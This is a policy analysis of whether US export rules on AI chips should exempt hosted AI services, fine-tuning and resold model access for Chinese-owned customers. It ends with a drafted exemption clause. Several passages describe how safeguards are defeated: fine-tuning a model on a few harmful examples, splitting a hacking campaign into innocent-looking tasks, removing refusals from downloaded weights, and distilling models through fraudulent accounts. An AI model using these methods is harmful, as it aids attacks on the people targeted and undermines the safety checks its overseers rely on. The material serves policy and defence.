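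Huizenga's principle works well for rental but less well for hosted inference, because export controls often restrict a machine without restricting everything it makes. The United States bars sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, for example, but Chinese phone makers can buy many of the chips that foreign factories make with such tools. A product that is dangerous in itself, as BIS considers AI chips to be, needs its own control. Anyone who objects to hosted models on security grounds therefore has to show that the models' answers are dangerous, or that selling them strengthens China in some other way.

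### What the documented cases involve

Most of the cases that lawmakers and journalists cite involve rented chips. Tan describes a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, which supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed over the possible diversion of chips. An allegation that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used chips in Thailand also concerns rented hardware.

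*Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, from Tom's Hardware, summarises a 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 public Chinese tender documents. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through the cloud. Most of the examples involve servers, but Sichuan University wanted 40 million tokens from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, to develop a generative AI platform.

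The table compares five cases with the threshold that § 744.24 now sets, although none of these customers faced it at the time.

| Customer | Service | Reported size | Compared with 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Chips rented from a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | About 45 times |
| INF Tech | Chips rented in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 7 times, if they match the B200 |
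| A Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | Rented servers | 4,000 A100s | About 1.7 times |
| Shenzhen University | Rented AWS servers | About $28,000 | Far below |
| Sichuan University | Hosted inference on Azure | 40 million tokens | Far below |

Sichuan University ordered only 40 million tokens, which one server with eight chips could generate in about 45 minutes at the speed DeepSeek reported in 2025. The case shows that a Chinese state university could buy hosted inference, but it is not evidence that the university did anything harmful with it.

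The records are clearer about how the universities bought these services. Sichuan University bought its tokens from a local company, Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology, and Shenzhen University reached AWS through another, Yunda Technology. A provider that checked only the company paying the bill could have missed that a university was using the service.

The scarcity of known cases involving hosted models is weak evidence that those models are safe. Journalists can trace the shipments, buildings and large contracts involved in a deal for thousands of chips, but a company that pays for a few million tokens by card leaves almost no public record. The public usually learns of misuse only when the provider notices it and chooses to publish.

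### Using the answers directly

A customer can do harm with a hosted model just by prompting it, without access to its weights. An intelligence service might have it translate intercepted messages, summarise thousands of foreign documents or write software that searches social media. Hackers might use it to find flaws in a target's software and write programs that exploit them.

The evidence is clearest for hacking and surveillance. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. In October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help designing tools to monitor social media.

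A chip threshold would do little to stop this kind of use. Twenty AI agents that each write 100 tokens a second need only about one H800 at DeepSeek's 2025 rate, not counting the chips that process their input. A larger model might need several. The attackers Anthropic described were also using a company that did not sell to China, so they were already prepared to hide their identities.

For military work, renting chips would often be more useful than using a managed service. A renter can load a model with downloadable weights, remove its tendency to refuse requests, and avoid sending each question to an American company that might read it. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers from institutions including the People's Liberation Army's main research academy had built a military chatbot on Llama, Meta's downloadable model, which they could do without any American cloud service.

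Hackers have more reason to want the best hosted model. Epoch AI found that downloadable models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is long enough to matter when defenders are racing to repair newly discovered flaws. A hacker could not get the better model by renting chips, because its developer keeps the weights.

The objection is therefore strong for cyber operations, but it mostly supports controlling particular models and users. The rules that Wyden and Cornyn want would apply to helping a spy agency regardless of where the chips were or how few the agency used. BIS could exempt ordinary hosted inference from § 744.24 and still prohibit that help. Without such rules, even if BIS refused the exemption, spy agencies could still make small amounts of use of a model hosted in Johor, or unlimited use of one hosted in Virginia, unless another control stopped them.

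### Distillation

Distillation uses a hosted model to improve another one. A developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large set of questions on subjects such as programming or mathematics. The developer discards answers that fail a test, then trains its own model, the student, to produce the rest. The student can learn methods as well as facts if the answers include the teacher's reasoning. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the developer can use the grades in reinforcement learning.

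Hosted services normally return only text, which limits what the student model can learn. Someone with the teacher model's weights can also see the probability it gave to every possible next token, and a student learns more from those probabilities than from the chosen token alone. Many providers also hide or shorten the teacher's reasoning. Distillation still works on text alone, particularly for tasks such as programming, where the developer can test each answer automatically.

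Several laboratories published figures on distillation in 2026. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek had also used Claude as a grader. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the US government has made similar accusations and that Alibaba is among the companies accused.

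Such campaigns need little computing power. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (an assumption, since agents can produce far more), the total would be 32 billion tokens. The 758 chips at which § 744.24 begins to apply would generate that many in a little over six hours, at the speed DeepSeek reported for servers that only generate output. The output would cost $480,000 at $15 per million tokens. A TPP limit designed to stop the training of advanced models would therefore allow enough output for one of the largest distillation campaigns yet reported.

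Training on that text also takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. By the same rule of thumb, one pass over 32 billion tokens with a 100-billion-weight student takes about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or around 0.3% of the 6 × 10²⁴ needed for the full training run, and 758 H200s could do it in less than a day. But the student must already be a capable model, and making it one takes the other 99.7%. Distillation therefore adds to what a company can do with its training chips, but is not much use to a company that has none.

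How far distillation closes the gap with American models is disputed. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican who sponsored the AI Cyber Defense Act in October 2026, told Johnson that Chinese companies could "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of what American ones spend. He gave no source for the figure. The laboratories making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and the published counts measure how much text was taken but not how much the student models improved. Chinese developers have also made many advances of their own, and can distil from downloadable models without anyone's permission.

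Even so, distillation is the strongest security objection to exempting hosted inference, because a company can query the best American models only if somebody sells it access. Renting 10,000 chips would let it train its own model or distil a downloadable one, but not distil those models.

Refusing the exemption would not solve the problem, though. The campaigns that Anthropic described used little computation and relied on false accounts with a company that had already banned Chinese-owned customers. Harrigan's bill would instead have NIST develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation. An exemption would make matters worse if it led providers to sell large volumes openly to Chinese AI developers, who would no longer need thousands of false accounts, but it would make little difference if those developers still could not buy.

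### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a customer more influence over a model than asking it questions does. An intelligence contractor could supply examples of the reports it wants, with the right format and technical vocabulary, and get a model that writes them reliably. The provider usually keeps the adjusted weights, so the contractor could not download the model or run it after losing its account.

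Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that they could make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Providers have since become better at screening training data and testing the finished model, but they still can't assume that a model will refuse dangerous requests after fine-tuning just because it did so before.

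Fine-tuning, like distillation, takes little computation. If a customer uploads 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and the provider trains on them three times, a 100-billion-weight model needs about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H200 could do that in a little over six hours. A limit on total computing power would catch only fine-tuning on an industrial scale.

Renting chips gives a customer more freedom to fine-tune than a managed service does. The customer can choose any downloadable model, use secret data without showing it to a provider, change every part of the process and keep the weights. Tan judges that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The claim about training is true only of the very largest models. If the chips match the B200, they could finish the 100-billion-weight training run in about 34 days, though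 a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a year and a half.

A contractor with secret data has good reason to avoid American fine-tuning services regardless of the rules. The greater risk is a customer who uses harmless-looking data for a harmful purpose, such as a hacker who presents examples of attacks as material for a security course. Because fine-tuning lets customers customise a model and can also let them weaken its safeguards, the security case against exempting it is stronger than the case against exempting plain hosted inference, even though fine-tuning often takes little computation.

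### Domestic chips freed for training

The security objection whose effect is hardest to observe is that American managed services free up chips in China for training. Suppose a Hangzhou software company uses an American hosted model for its programmers. A Chinese cloud would otherwise have needed chips to answer those requests. The owner of those chips can now use them to train a model or sell the capacity to somebody else who will train one. In that case, the American provider has helped Chinese training without giving the Hangzhou company control of any chips.

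Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has used similar reasoning about chips sold to China. In remarks that Sen. Banks's office (2026) published, he said that computing power for civil use "is the same compute that goes into China for military use". Lawmakers do not seem to have made this argument about hosted models, but it applies to them too, since any outside supply of computing lets a country use more of its own for something else.

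Nobody has measured how much computing capacity would be freed, but the earlier estimate of 960 H800s for the customers that Anthropic turned away in 2025 gives an idea. Those chips total 15.2 million TPP, less than 3% of what Tencent rented in its Japanese deal, and would take about six months to complete the 100-billion-weight training run. Even if Chinese-owned customers bought ten times as much, the freed capacity would be little more than a quarter of Tencent's contract.

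The freed chips would also be less useful for training than rented ones. A Chinese cloud that runs inference on Huawei chips may not be able to link them into an efficient training cluster, while a company that rents 15,000 B200s gets chips, connections and software suited to training. Reinforcement learning weakens this reply, because much of its computation is ordinary inference, used to generate attempts at problems. A developer could use the freed Huawei chips to generate these attempts and reserve its better Nvidia chips for updating the model's weights.

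Providers cannot easily dismiss this objection while also claiming that Chinese clouds would take their customers. If a customer would otherwise buy from Alibaba, serving it from Johor frees some of Alibaba's chips. If the customer would otherwise do without AI, serving it frees no chips, but refusing it would also bring Alibaba no business. Anyone who assumes in a submission to BIS that every lost customer would move to a Chinese cloud should use the same assumption when estimating freed chips.

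The security objection is strongest, and the commercial argument weakest, while Chinese clouds are short of chips, as they are now. Once chips are plentiful, the freed capacity is worth little, and the lost revenue and experience matter more. BIS should therefore expect the commercial argument to strengthen relative to the security objection as Chinese production grows.

The report that Husted and Warner propose would include how many tokens important Chinese models process worldwide and what share runs on each company's hardware. Officials could combine those figures with the providers' own sales to Chinese-owned customers to estimate how many chips the American services replace. At present, the objection is sound in principle, but the amounts involved look small compared with rental.

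### What the provider can prevent

Providers answer these objections by saying that they keep control. The customer never receives the weights, and the provider can refuse dangerous requests and close an account at any time. All three points are true of ordinary hosted inference, but they offer different amounts of protection.

Keeping the weights is the most dependable of the three. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips can copy it to China before anyone objects, and later restrictions cannot take it back. A company that relies on a hosted model loses access to it when the account is closed, but keeps whatever it has already obtained, including code, stolen documents and text for distillation. Keeping the weights therefore protects much better against a customer that needs continuing access than against one that needs a single large set of outputs.

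The provider must also protect the model's weights from theft. To serve a model from Johor, it has to put a copy of the weights on servers there, where local staff, contractors or intruders might reach it. This risk exists no matter who the customers are. An exemption would increase it only if it led the provider to open more sites or use less secure ones. Still, BIS might reasonably ask how the provider protects the weights before relying on the claim that customers cannot obtain them.

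Refusals are less dependable. The model is trained to decline certain requests, and separate programs may scan its inputs and outputs. In the campaign Anthropic described, the attackers got around these safeguards by dividing the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and by claiming to work for a cybersecurity firm. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every model it had tested, although newer safeguards took much more effort to defeat.

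Providers also have difficulty telling what a request is for. The same question about a software flaw could come from a hospital's security team or from somebody planning to attack the hospital, and a harmless request for a calculus lesson could be one of a million that a competitor is collecting. To distinguish these cases, a provider needs to look at many requests together and know something about the customer. A provider that rents out chips has even less information for judging a customer's purpose.

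A provider can close an account only after it finds the problem. Anthropic took about ten days to investigate the hacking campaign, banning accounts as it identified them. It reported that one network behind the distillation campaigns had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When a provider closes some accounts in such a network, the operator can move to others. A company with an office, a contract and a verified owner has more to lose, which is one argument for selling to known Chinese customers under conditions instead of leaving them to resellers.

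This all depends on whether the provider monitors how customers use its service. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical means. That mostly applies to renting out computing power. Many providers of hosted models do scan for abuse, but some business contracts bar them from storing requests or limit who may read them. A provider that cites its ability to refuse requests should have to disclose whether it scans the traffic of the customers it wants exempted and how long it keeps the records.

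### What American agencies might learn

Some supporters of cloud access argue that Chinese use could help American intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. Tan writes that if Chinese developers work on American services, intelligence agencies may learn what those developers are doing and how advanced they are.

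The argument fits hosted inference better than rental in one respect. A renter can encrypt its files and run software that the provider never sees. The provider of a hosted model has to process each request in readable form, so the requests could reveal that a company is designing a chip, looking for flaws in a particular program or having trouble with its own model. However, rental may reveal more about China's most advanced AI work, because training a large model leaves signs in the number of chips used, the traffic between them and the length of the run.

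The customers that American intelligence agencies most want to watch are also the most likely to avoid American AI services. Tan thinks the most likely reason Chinese companies rent chips in third countries rather than in the United States is that Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. A military laboratory that is this careful about where it rents chips is unlikely to enter its plans into an American chatbot. The agencies would probably learn more about ordinary businesses, careless officials and hackers who need the best model badly enough to accept the risk.

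A provider that notices something suspicious might not be allowed to report it. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office says companies generally may not disclose customer content or records to the government, and the Cloud Security Act would relax this for suspected misuse by customers linked to adversaries. The bill could help with hosted models if the final text treats their providers as cloud computing providers. But reporting would be voluntary, so a company that never examined its traffic would have nothing to report and would not breach any duty. Under the surveillance law, the agencies decide what to collect, but they need to know which accounts to ask about.

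The argument is also in tension with the commercial one. American providers want foreign customers to trust them with business data, and a public claim that hosted models are useful for spying would give a Thai bank another reason to choose a Chinese supplier. Beijing could also use the claim to justify keeping American models out.

Tan leaves open whether the intelligence is worth the harm to security. Outsiders cannot settle this because any evidence that the method works would be secret. Even a provider may not know what the agencies have learned from its service. Both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would require Commerce to inform Congress about planned regulations, in a classified setting where necessary. BIS could likewise ask the agencies for an assessment, classified if necessary, before it decides on an exemption. It could disregard the intelligence argument if they can't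 identify anything useful they have learned from hosted services.

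## Writing the exemption

An official who decides to exempt some managed AI services should first choose the exemption's legal form, because it determines who must show that a service qualifies and what happens if nobody reviews the decision. The official then needs wording that distinguishes managed services from compute rental and classifies products that fall between the two.

### The legal form

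Section 744.24 applies to data centres that provide access to computing power, and BIS could define "access" as the ability to run one's own software on the chips. Hosted inference would then fall outside the section without the provider having to file an application or report, and in a dispute the government would have to show that the service did give access. One drawback is that if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS wrote rules under it, lawyers would argue that "access" meant the same thing there. A definition is also a poor place for conditions, such as a requirement to check who owns a customer, because failing to check does not change the customer's access to the chips.

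With an exclusion, BIS would keep the definition unchanged and lift the licence requirement for certain services, as it did for commercial recommender systems. BIS could attach conditions, and the exclusion would affect only § 744.24.

A licence exception would leave the requirement in place, and the exporter would have to be able to show that it met the exception's terms. Most end-use controls in the EAR allow few licence exceptions, so BIS would probably have to amend § 744.24 to permit a new one. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because an exporter decides whether an exception applies when it ships the chips, but whether a service is managed depends on what the provider sells afterwards. The provider in Johor could ship 5,000 H200s under the exception for its chat model and six months later rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer. BIS would then have to treat the rental as a change of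 use.

BIS has also approved facilities rather than individual shipments. In October 2024 it extended its validated end user programme to data centres, letting those that accepted security conditions receive controlled chips through a streamlined process, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A facility could similarly promise to sell Chinese-owned customers only managed services. That would suit a provider with its own data centres, but one that leases chips would depend on their owner to apply. Approval could also be slow. When Commerce proposed in 2024 to approve providers' programmes for deterring abuse, BSA asked for a timeline for decisions, an exemption while an application was pending, and a chance to appeal.

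The remaining form is a general licence, in which BIS publishes permission for a class of transactions, usually for a fixed period. In May 2019 it issued a 90-day general licence for some dealings with Huawei, which it had just put on the Entity List. It renewed the licence several times and let it expire in August 2020. A provider is unlikely to build a data centre based on a 90-day permission, because it expects to use the chips for years.

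BIS can withdraw any of these by issuing another rule, and the November rule shows that it can do so without advance comment. The practical difference is that an exclusion continues if nobody acts, while a general licence ends. The commercial case for an exemption may strengthen as Chinese chip production grows, but the models that providers offer may also become more dangerous, so BIS has good reason to make itself decide again. An exclusion that expires after two or three years would force that decision and still give providers time to plan.

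BIS should also err toward an exemption that is too narrow rather than too broad. A provider that falls just outside the exemption can still apply for a licence. If BIS exempts a service by mistake, it may not find out until the customer has what it wanted.

Whichever form BIS chooses, the exemption should apply to computing power rather than to chips or buildings. Many data centres both host models and rent out servers. Exempting a whole building would also exempt its server rentals, while limiting the exemption to buildings that only host models would make it useless to companies such as Microsoft that sell both services. BIS could avoid both problems by stating that computing power supplied through an exempt service doesn't count towards the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, a point it left open for recommender systems.

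### Whether the customer can run its own software

The best-known test is whether the customer can run software that is "not predefined". It comes from the 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the proposal's definition of an infrastructure product intentionally expansive. The definition covers services that the provider maintains for the customer, as well as virtual servers and whole physical machines. It also covers products where the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications but doesn't manage the hardware.

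BIS had already separated control of software from control of chips, and an exemption needs the same distinction. It is also fairly easy to apply, because a provider knows whether its customers can load programs.

What counts as software is less clear, especially for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as "software programs" in its 2025 framework, but it put their weights in entry 4E091, where the E stands for technology (software entries have a D). If a customer uploads a model that it trained elsewhere and the provider's own serving program runs it, the provider could argue that its program is predefined and that the weights are only data. A drafter who wants to exclude customers' own models from the exemption should therefore address weights separately.

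A smaller problem is that a long prompt can work much like a program, with steps, conditions and a required format for the answer. If prompts counted as software, almost no hosted model would be exempt. The clause can avoid this by referring to software that runs on the controlled chips, because those chips still run only the provider's software.

### Whether the customer can supply or obtain the weights

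Some proposals would exempt a service only if the customer cannot choose the model. That is too strict, because most large providers let customers pick from a list. The exemption should say "supply" instead of "choose", so that a service could qualify if its customers can pick a model from the list but cannot add one.

A ban on obtaining the weights would resemble a condition exporters know from BIS's older opinions on hosted software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, those opinions applied only if foreign users could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The same condition would ensure that a customer of a hosted model could no longer use the model after losing its account.

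China's commerce ministry made a similar distinction when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces, websites, apps and software-as-a-service platforms. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with state television said online access stays outside the draft even when the service uses a controlled model. Under the draft, a Chinese developer could use a restricted model in Hangzhou to answer a Thai customer's questions without a licence, but might need one to put a copy of the model on a server in Bangkok.

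American providers can cite Beijing's draft as evidence that a government that wants to protect its AI can still leave remote use unrestricted. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the draft protects the models themselves, which foreign users of an online service never receive. Section 744.24 instead concerns the work that chips do for Chinese companies. The closest American equivalent to the Chinese draft was the control on model weights in entry 4E091, which BIS has removed.

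The Chinese exclusion may not last either. Officials in Beijing had discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

### Whether the customer has its own chips

A drafter could also require that customers share the chips. Sharing makes it harder for one customer to use the hardware as its own, and it matches how people commonly think chatbots run.

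However, large businesses often reserve capacity on a hosted model so that replies don't slow down at busy times. A bank that reserves 50 chips can do only what it could do on a shared pool, because the provider's model runs on them either way. A sharing requirement would also discourage the provider in Johor from putting its Chinese-owned customers on separate chips, even though separating them makes their use much easier to count. Dedicated chips matter mainly when the customer also supplies the model, because the service then differs little from rental. The conditions on software and weights already cover that case, so a sharing requirement would add little.

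### Limits on customers

The security objections are strongest for particular users, so an exemption needs to exclude some of those users. In 2023 CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published two options for controlling Chinese use of American cloud services. The first, which they advised against, was to control any service that gave a user located in China access to an advanced chip. The second was to bar American providers from supplying any cloud service in support of military, security or intelligence work in China, whether or not it used advanced chips.

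One option, a control on access to an advanced chip, leaves unclear whether it covers hosted inference, as § 744.24 does. The other, a control on any cloud service, clearly covers hosted models, but only for the users and purposes that worry the government.

CSET argued that both options had to rest on BIS's power over US persons (American citizens, residents and companies, and anyone in the United States), because the EAR's other controls apply only to goods, software and technology, not services. BIS avoided this limit in November 2026 by controlling the movement and use of the chips. Its power over US persons is still relevant to limits on customers. BIS rules already barred US persons from knowingly supporting military-intelligence users, a narrow group, and in December 2022 Congress let BIS extend the ban to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. Senators Wyden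 and Cornyn were still asking for that extension in August 2026.

A rule on US persons has gaps. CSET gives the example of a French company's data centre in Indonesia, which the United States could reach only if a US person took part in the sale. The French company could avoid the rule by keeping Americans out of its sales and support teams. Separately established foreign subsidiaries of American companies are not US persons, although their American employees are.

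A condition in the exemption would cover the French company if its chips were subject to the EAR, because § 744.24 depends on the chips, not the seller's nationality. But the condition would not affect services outside § 744.24, such as small-scale use or a model hosted in Virginia. BIS therefore needs the customer condition for large services abroad and the rule on US persons for the rest.

Military customers are hard to recognise. CSET considers it nearly impossible to be confident that a Chinese entity is purely commercial, partly because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. If BIS required providers to prove that every customer was purely commercial, few Chinese-owned companies would qualify. A condition based on the EAR's standard of knowledge is more workable. The provider should lose the exemption only for the customer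 concerned, because otherwise one well-disguised account could put an entire data centre in breach.

### Limits on capability, volume and use

BIS could exempt only less capable models, and China's draft offers one way to define them. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters.

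Parameters are easy to count but a poor guide to what a model can do. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for each token takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on 10 trillion tokens. Training a model of the same size that uses only 50 billion parameters for each token takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations on the same data, a fortieth as many. A limit based on "world-leading capabilities" is closer to the concern, but somebody has to test for them and settle disputes about the results.

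A capability limit also has a commercial flaw. An exemption restricted to older models would be safe, but few customers would need it, because Chinese clouds already offer good models of their own. Chinese-owned customers therefore have the least reason to pay for an American model that is far from the best.

BIS could instead exempt a hosted model once a downloadable one of similar ability exists. The EAR already have a procedure for relaxing controls on items that are available from foreign suppliers. Based on the lags reported earlier, an American model would qualify roughly three months after its release, or later if BIS compared models on cybersecurity. This standard is logical because refusing the service would deny the customer little. But it would not help providers sell their newest models, and BIS would have to keep comparing models as long as the exemption lasted.

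Volume limits are simpler, and a provider can measure tokens or operations for each customer, but they are bad at separating ordinary use from distillation. If 10,000 programmers at a Chinese-owned company each used agents that write a million tokens a day, the company would generate 10 billion tokens a day and in just over three days would pass the 32 billion estimated earlier for one of the largest distillation campaigns. BSA conceded a similar weakness in its own proposed limit on training computation. It said the limit could cover too much, because infrastructure providers can't tell what large amounts of computing are for, and too little, because some smaller models are powerful.

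A volume limit would better address the objection that American services free up Chinese chips for training, because the number of chips freed depends on how much the services are used. That effect looks small for now. BIS could reasonably leave volume uncapped at first and require providers to report their largest Chinese-owned customers, so it has figures when the exemption comes up for renewal.

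An exemption can limit use by listing either permitted uses or prohibited ones. A permitted list might include transcription, translation and spam filtering. It suits products built for one purpose, because the provider can ensure that a transcription service, for example, produces only transcripts. A general chat model can do all of those jobs and many others, so a permitted list would either exclude it or rely on customers' promises to use it only for the listed purposes.

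For general models, a short list of prohibited uses is more practical. Other parts of the EAR already cover weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and the exemption should state that those controls still apply. The main addition would be a ban on distillation, which here means using the model's answers to train a competing general-purpose model. Many providers already include this ban in their terms of service, but a customer that breaks it risks little more than losing its account. If the ban were also a condition of the exemption, a provider that knowingly ignored distillation could lose the exemption and be over the threshold without a licence.

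The real texts described so far would treat two common services as follows.

| Text | What it depends on | Provider's own hosted model | Customer's own model on a private endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 customer-identification proposal | Whether the customer can run software that is not predefined | Outside | Unclear, because weights may not be software |
| CNAS and CSET, control on chip access | Whether a user in China gets access to an advanced chip | Unclear | Probably covered |
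| CNAS and CSET, control on sensitive users | Whether the service supports military, security or intelligence work in China | Covered for that work only | Covered for that work only |
| China's October 2026 draft | Whether somebody deploys a restricted model overseas | Outside if users reach it online from China | Covered if the endpoint is abroad and the model contains restricted technology |

### Fine-tuning

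Fine-tuning resembles hosted inference in that the provider's program runs on the chips and the provider usually keeps the finished weights. But the customer influences the model through the data, and with enough data that influence amounts to training. A customer that could upload trillions of tokens for the provider's program to train on would get a substantially new model without writing any code.

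The amount of computation separates the two cases fairly well. The job described earlier, with 5,000 examples, takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training a student model of the same size for one pass over the text from a large distillation campaign takes about 1.9 × 10²². A yearly limit of 10²¹ operations per customer, roughly what one H200 can do in a month, would allow about 110 of the smaller jobs but only a nineteenth of the distillation pass.

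The limit would not stop a customer from weakening a model's safeguards with a few harmful examples. To prevent this, BIS would have to require providers to screen the customer's data and test the adjusted model. Some services also let the customer supply a small program that scores the model's answers during training. This need not disqualify the service from the exemption if the program runs on ordinary processors.

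### Customers' own models and private endpoints

A Chinese AI developer needs chips both to train its model and to run it for the public. If the exemption covered models that customers supply, the developer could train in China and serve its users from American chips in Johor. SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese laboratories to move in this direction because of the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. They may have the hardware to train in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there.

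BIS has good reason to exclude these services from the exemption, because the developer chooses the most important program, gets the revenue and can keep the chips it has in its home country for training.

China's draft would also restrict some of the same deployments. A Chinese company might need Beijing's permission to send an unreleased model to a server in Malaysia, and the server's operator might also need a licence from Washington. According to AsiaOne, the draft would simplify licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas, and would not cover technology already public through open-source releases.

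Public models are the difficult part of this category because the provider may download the weights itself when a customer asks for a private endpoint. A condition that the customer must not supply the weights would then depend on who downloaded the file, which doesn't affect what the chips do. More useful tests are whether the provider offers the model to everyone and whether the customer developed it.

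### Agents that run code

Many hosted models now work as agents. When a customer asks for a program, the model writes the code, runs it in an isolated environment and revises it if there are errors. The customer's request therefore causes the provider's machines to run software that the provider has never seen. Under a literal reading of the 2024 test, an ordinary business chatbot with this feature could count as infrastructure.

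Section 744.24 does not control the ordinary processors that normally run such code, so the exemption can allow the code there and ban customers' software only on the controlled chips. The ban should also cover code that the model writes for the customer. Otherwise, if the provider attached an H200 to the isolated environment, a customer could have the agent write and run code to train a model on it, and the service would become compute rental.

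### Resellers

The 2024 proposal would have held American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. According to BSA, a provider would have had to close a reseller's account if there was evidence that the reseller was not making good-faith efforts to prevent abuse, and end the relationship if the reseller did not fix the problem within 30 days. BSA objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems. BIS expected the proposal to directly affect about 25 core providers, but its upper estimate included almost 2,000 firms that resell services, as Morrison Foerster reported in 2024.

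BSA's objection is weaker for hosted models, because the provider processes every request that a reseller forwards. The provider still may not know who wrote those requests, though. Sichuan University's purchase through a local company shows how easily a provider can know the buyer without knowing the user.

Resellers also differ in what they add. A Vietnamese company that builds an accounting product on a hosted model decides what the model does, and its clients can use it only for accounts, so BIS could treat that company as the customer. If a reseller only forwards raw requests, the exemption should treat each of its users as a direct customer of the provider. Otherwise a developer that BIS had excluded could buy the same access through the reseller.

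### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's illustration and does not come from BIS or any company. It starts with the simplest version of the tests above.

> When calculating aggregate TPP under this section, do not count computing power that a provider uses for a managed AI service. In a managed AI service, the customer:
>
> (1) cannot run software of its own choice on items controlled by this section;
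>
> (2) does not supply the weights of the model; and
>
> (3) cannot obtain those weights.

A chatbot subscription easily qualifies for the exemption. If a Chinese-owned design firm in Singapore buys accounts for 200 employees, the employees can type requests and perhaps have the model run code on ordinary processors. Their use does not count towards the threshold, which is the intended result.

Suppose a Chinese-owned company reserves 2,000 H200s' worth of inference on an American model. Those chips total 31.7 million TPP, none of which counts under the clause. That is reasonable if the company makes games and has a large staff of programmers, because it can only use the chips to query the model. But it is too generous if the company develops AI, because the clause doesn't stop it from training on the model's output. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its whole service, 2,000 chips would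 generate 32 billion tokens in a little over four hours.

The clause would also exempt fine-tuning, because the provider's program does the training, the customer supplies data instead of weights, and the provider keeps the resulting model. The exemption would apply at any scale, from a job with 5,000 examples to one with 5 trillion tokens.

The clause also makes the opposite mistake, wrongly excluding a service that runs a Chinese open-weight model on a dedicated endpoint. The service fails the last condition because anyone, including the customer, can download the weights. A chatbot built on any downloadable model, even an American one, would fail for the same reason. If BIS corrected only this mistake, the clause would exempt too much. Moonshot could ask an American provider to download Kimi and run it on thousands of dedicated chips for Moonshot's own users, and the service would qualify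 because Moonshot had not supplied the weights.

A managed training job does not qualify for the exemption, and should not, because the customer's training code runs on the controlled chips. The customer usually also takes away the finished weights.

An amended clause could deal with these problems as follows.

> Computing power that a provider uses for a managed AI service does not count toward aggregate TPP under this section. In a managed AI service:
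>
> (1) the customer cannot run software of its own choice on items controlled by this section, either directly or through an AI model;
>
> (2) the provider offers the model to customers generally, and neither the customer nor an affiliate developed it;
>
> (3) the customer cannot obtain through the service any weights that are not already public; and
>
> (4) if the provider adapts the model using the customer's data, it uses no more than 10²¹ operations a year for that customer and its affiliates.
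>
> Computing power does count if the provider knows it is supplying it to or for a military, security or intelligence service, or a customer that uses the outputs to train a general-purpose AI model. Anyone who sends requests through a reseller is a customer. This paragraph expires two years after publication unless BIS renews it.

| Service | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Exempt, unless the model is downloadable | Exempt |
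| Large inference contract | Exempt for any customer | Exempt, unless the provider knows of a prohibited user or of distillation |
| Fine-tuning | Exempt at any scale | Exempt up to 10²¹ operations a year |
| Chinese open-weight model on a dedicated endpoint | Not exempt | Exempt, unless the customer or an affiliate developed the model |
| Managed training job | Not exempt | Not exempt |

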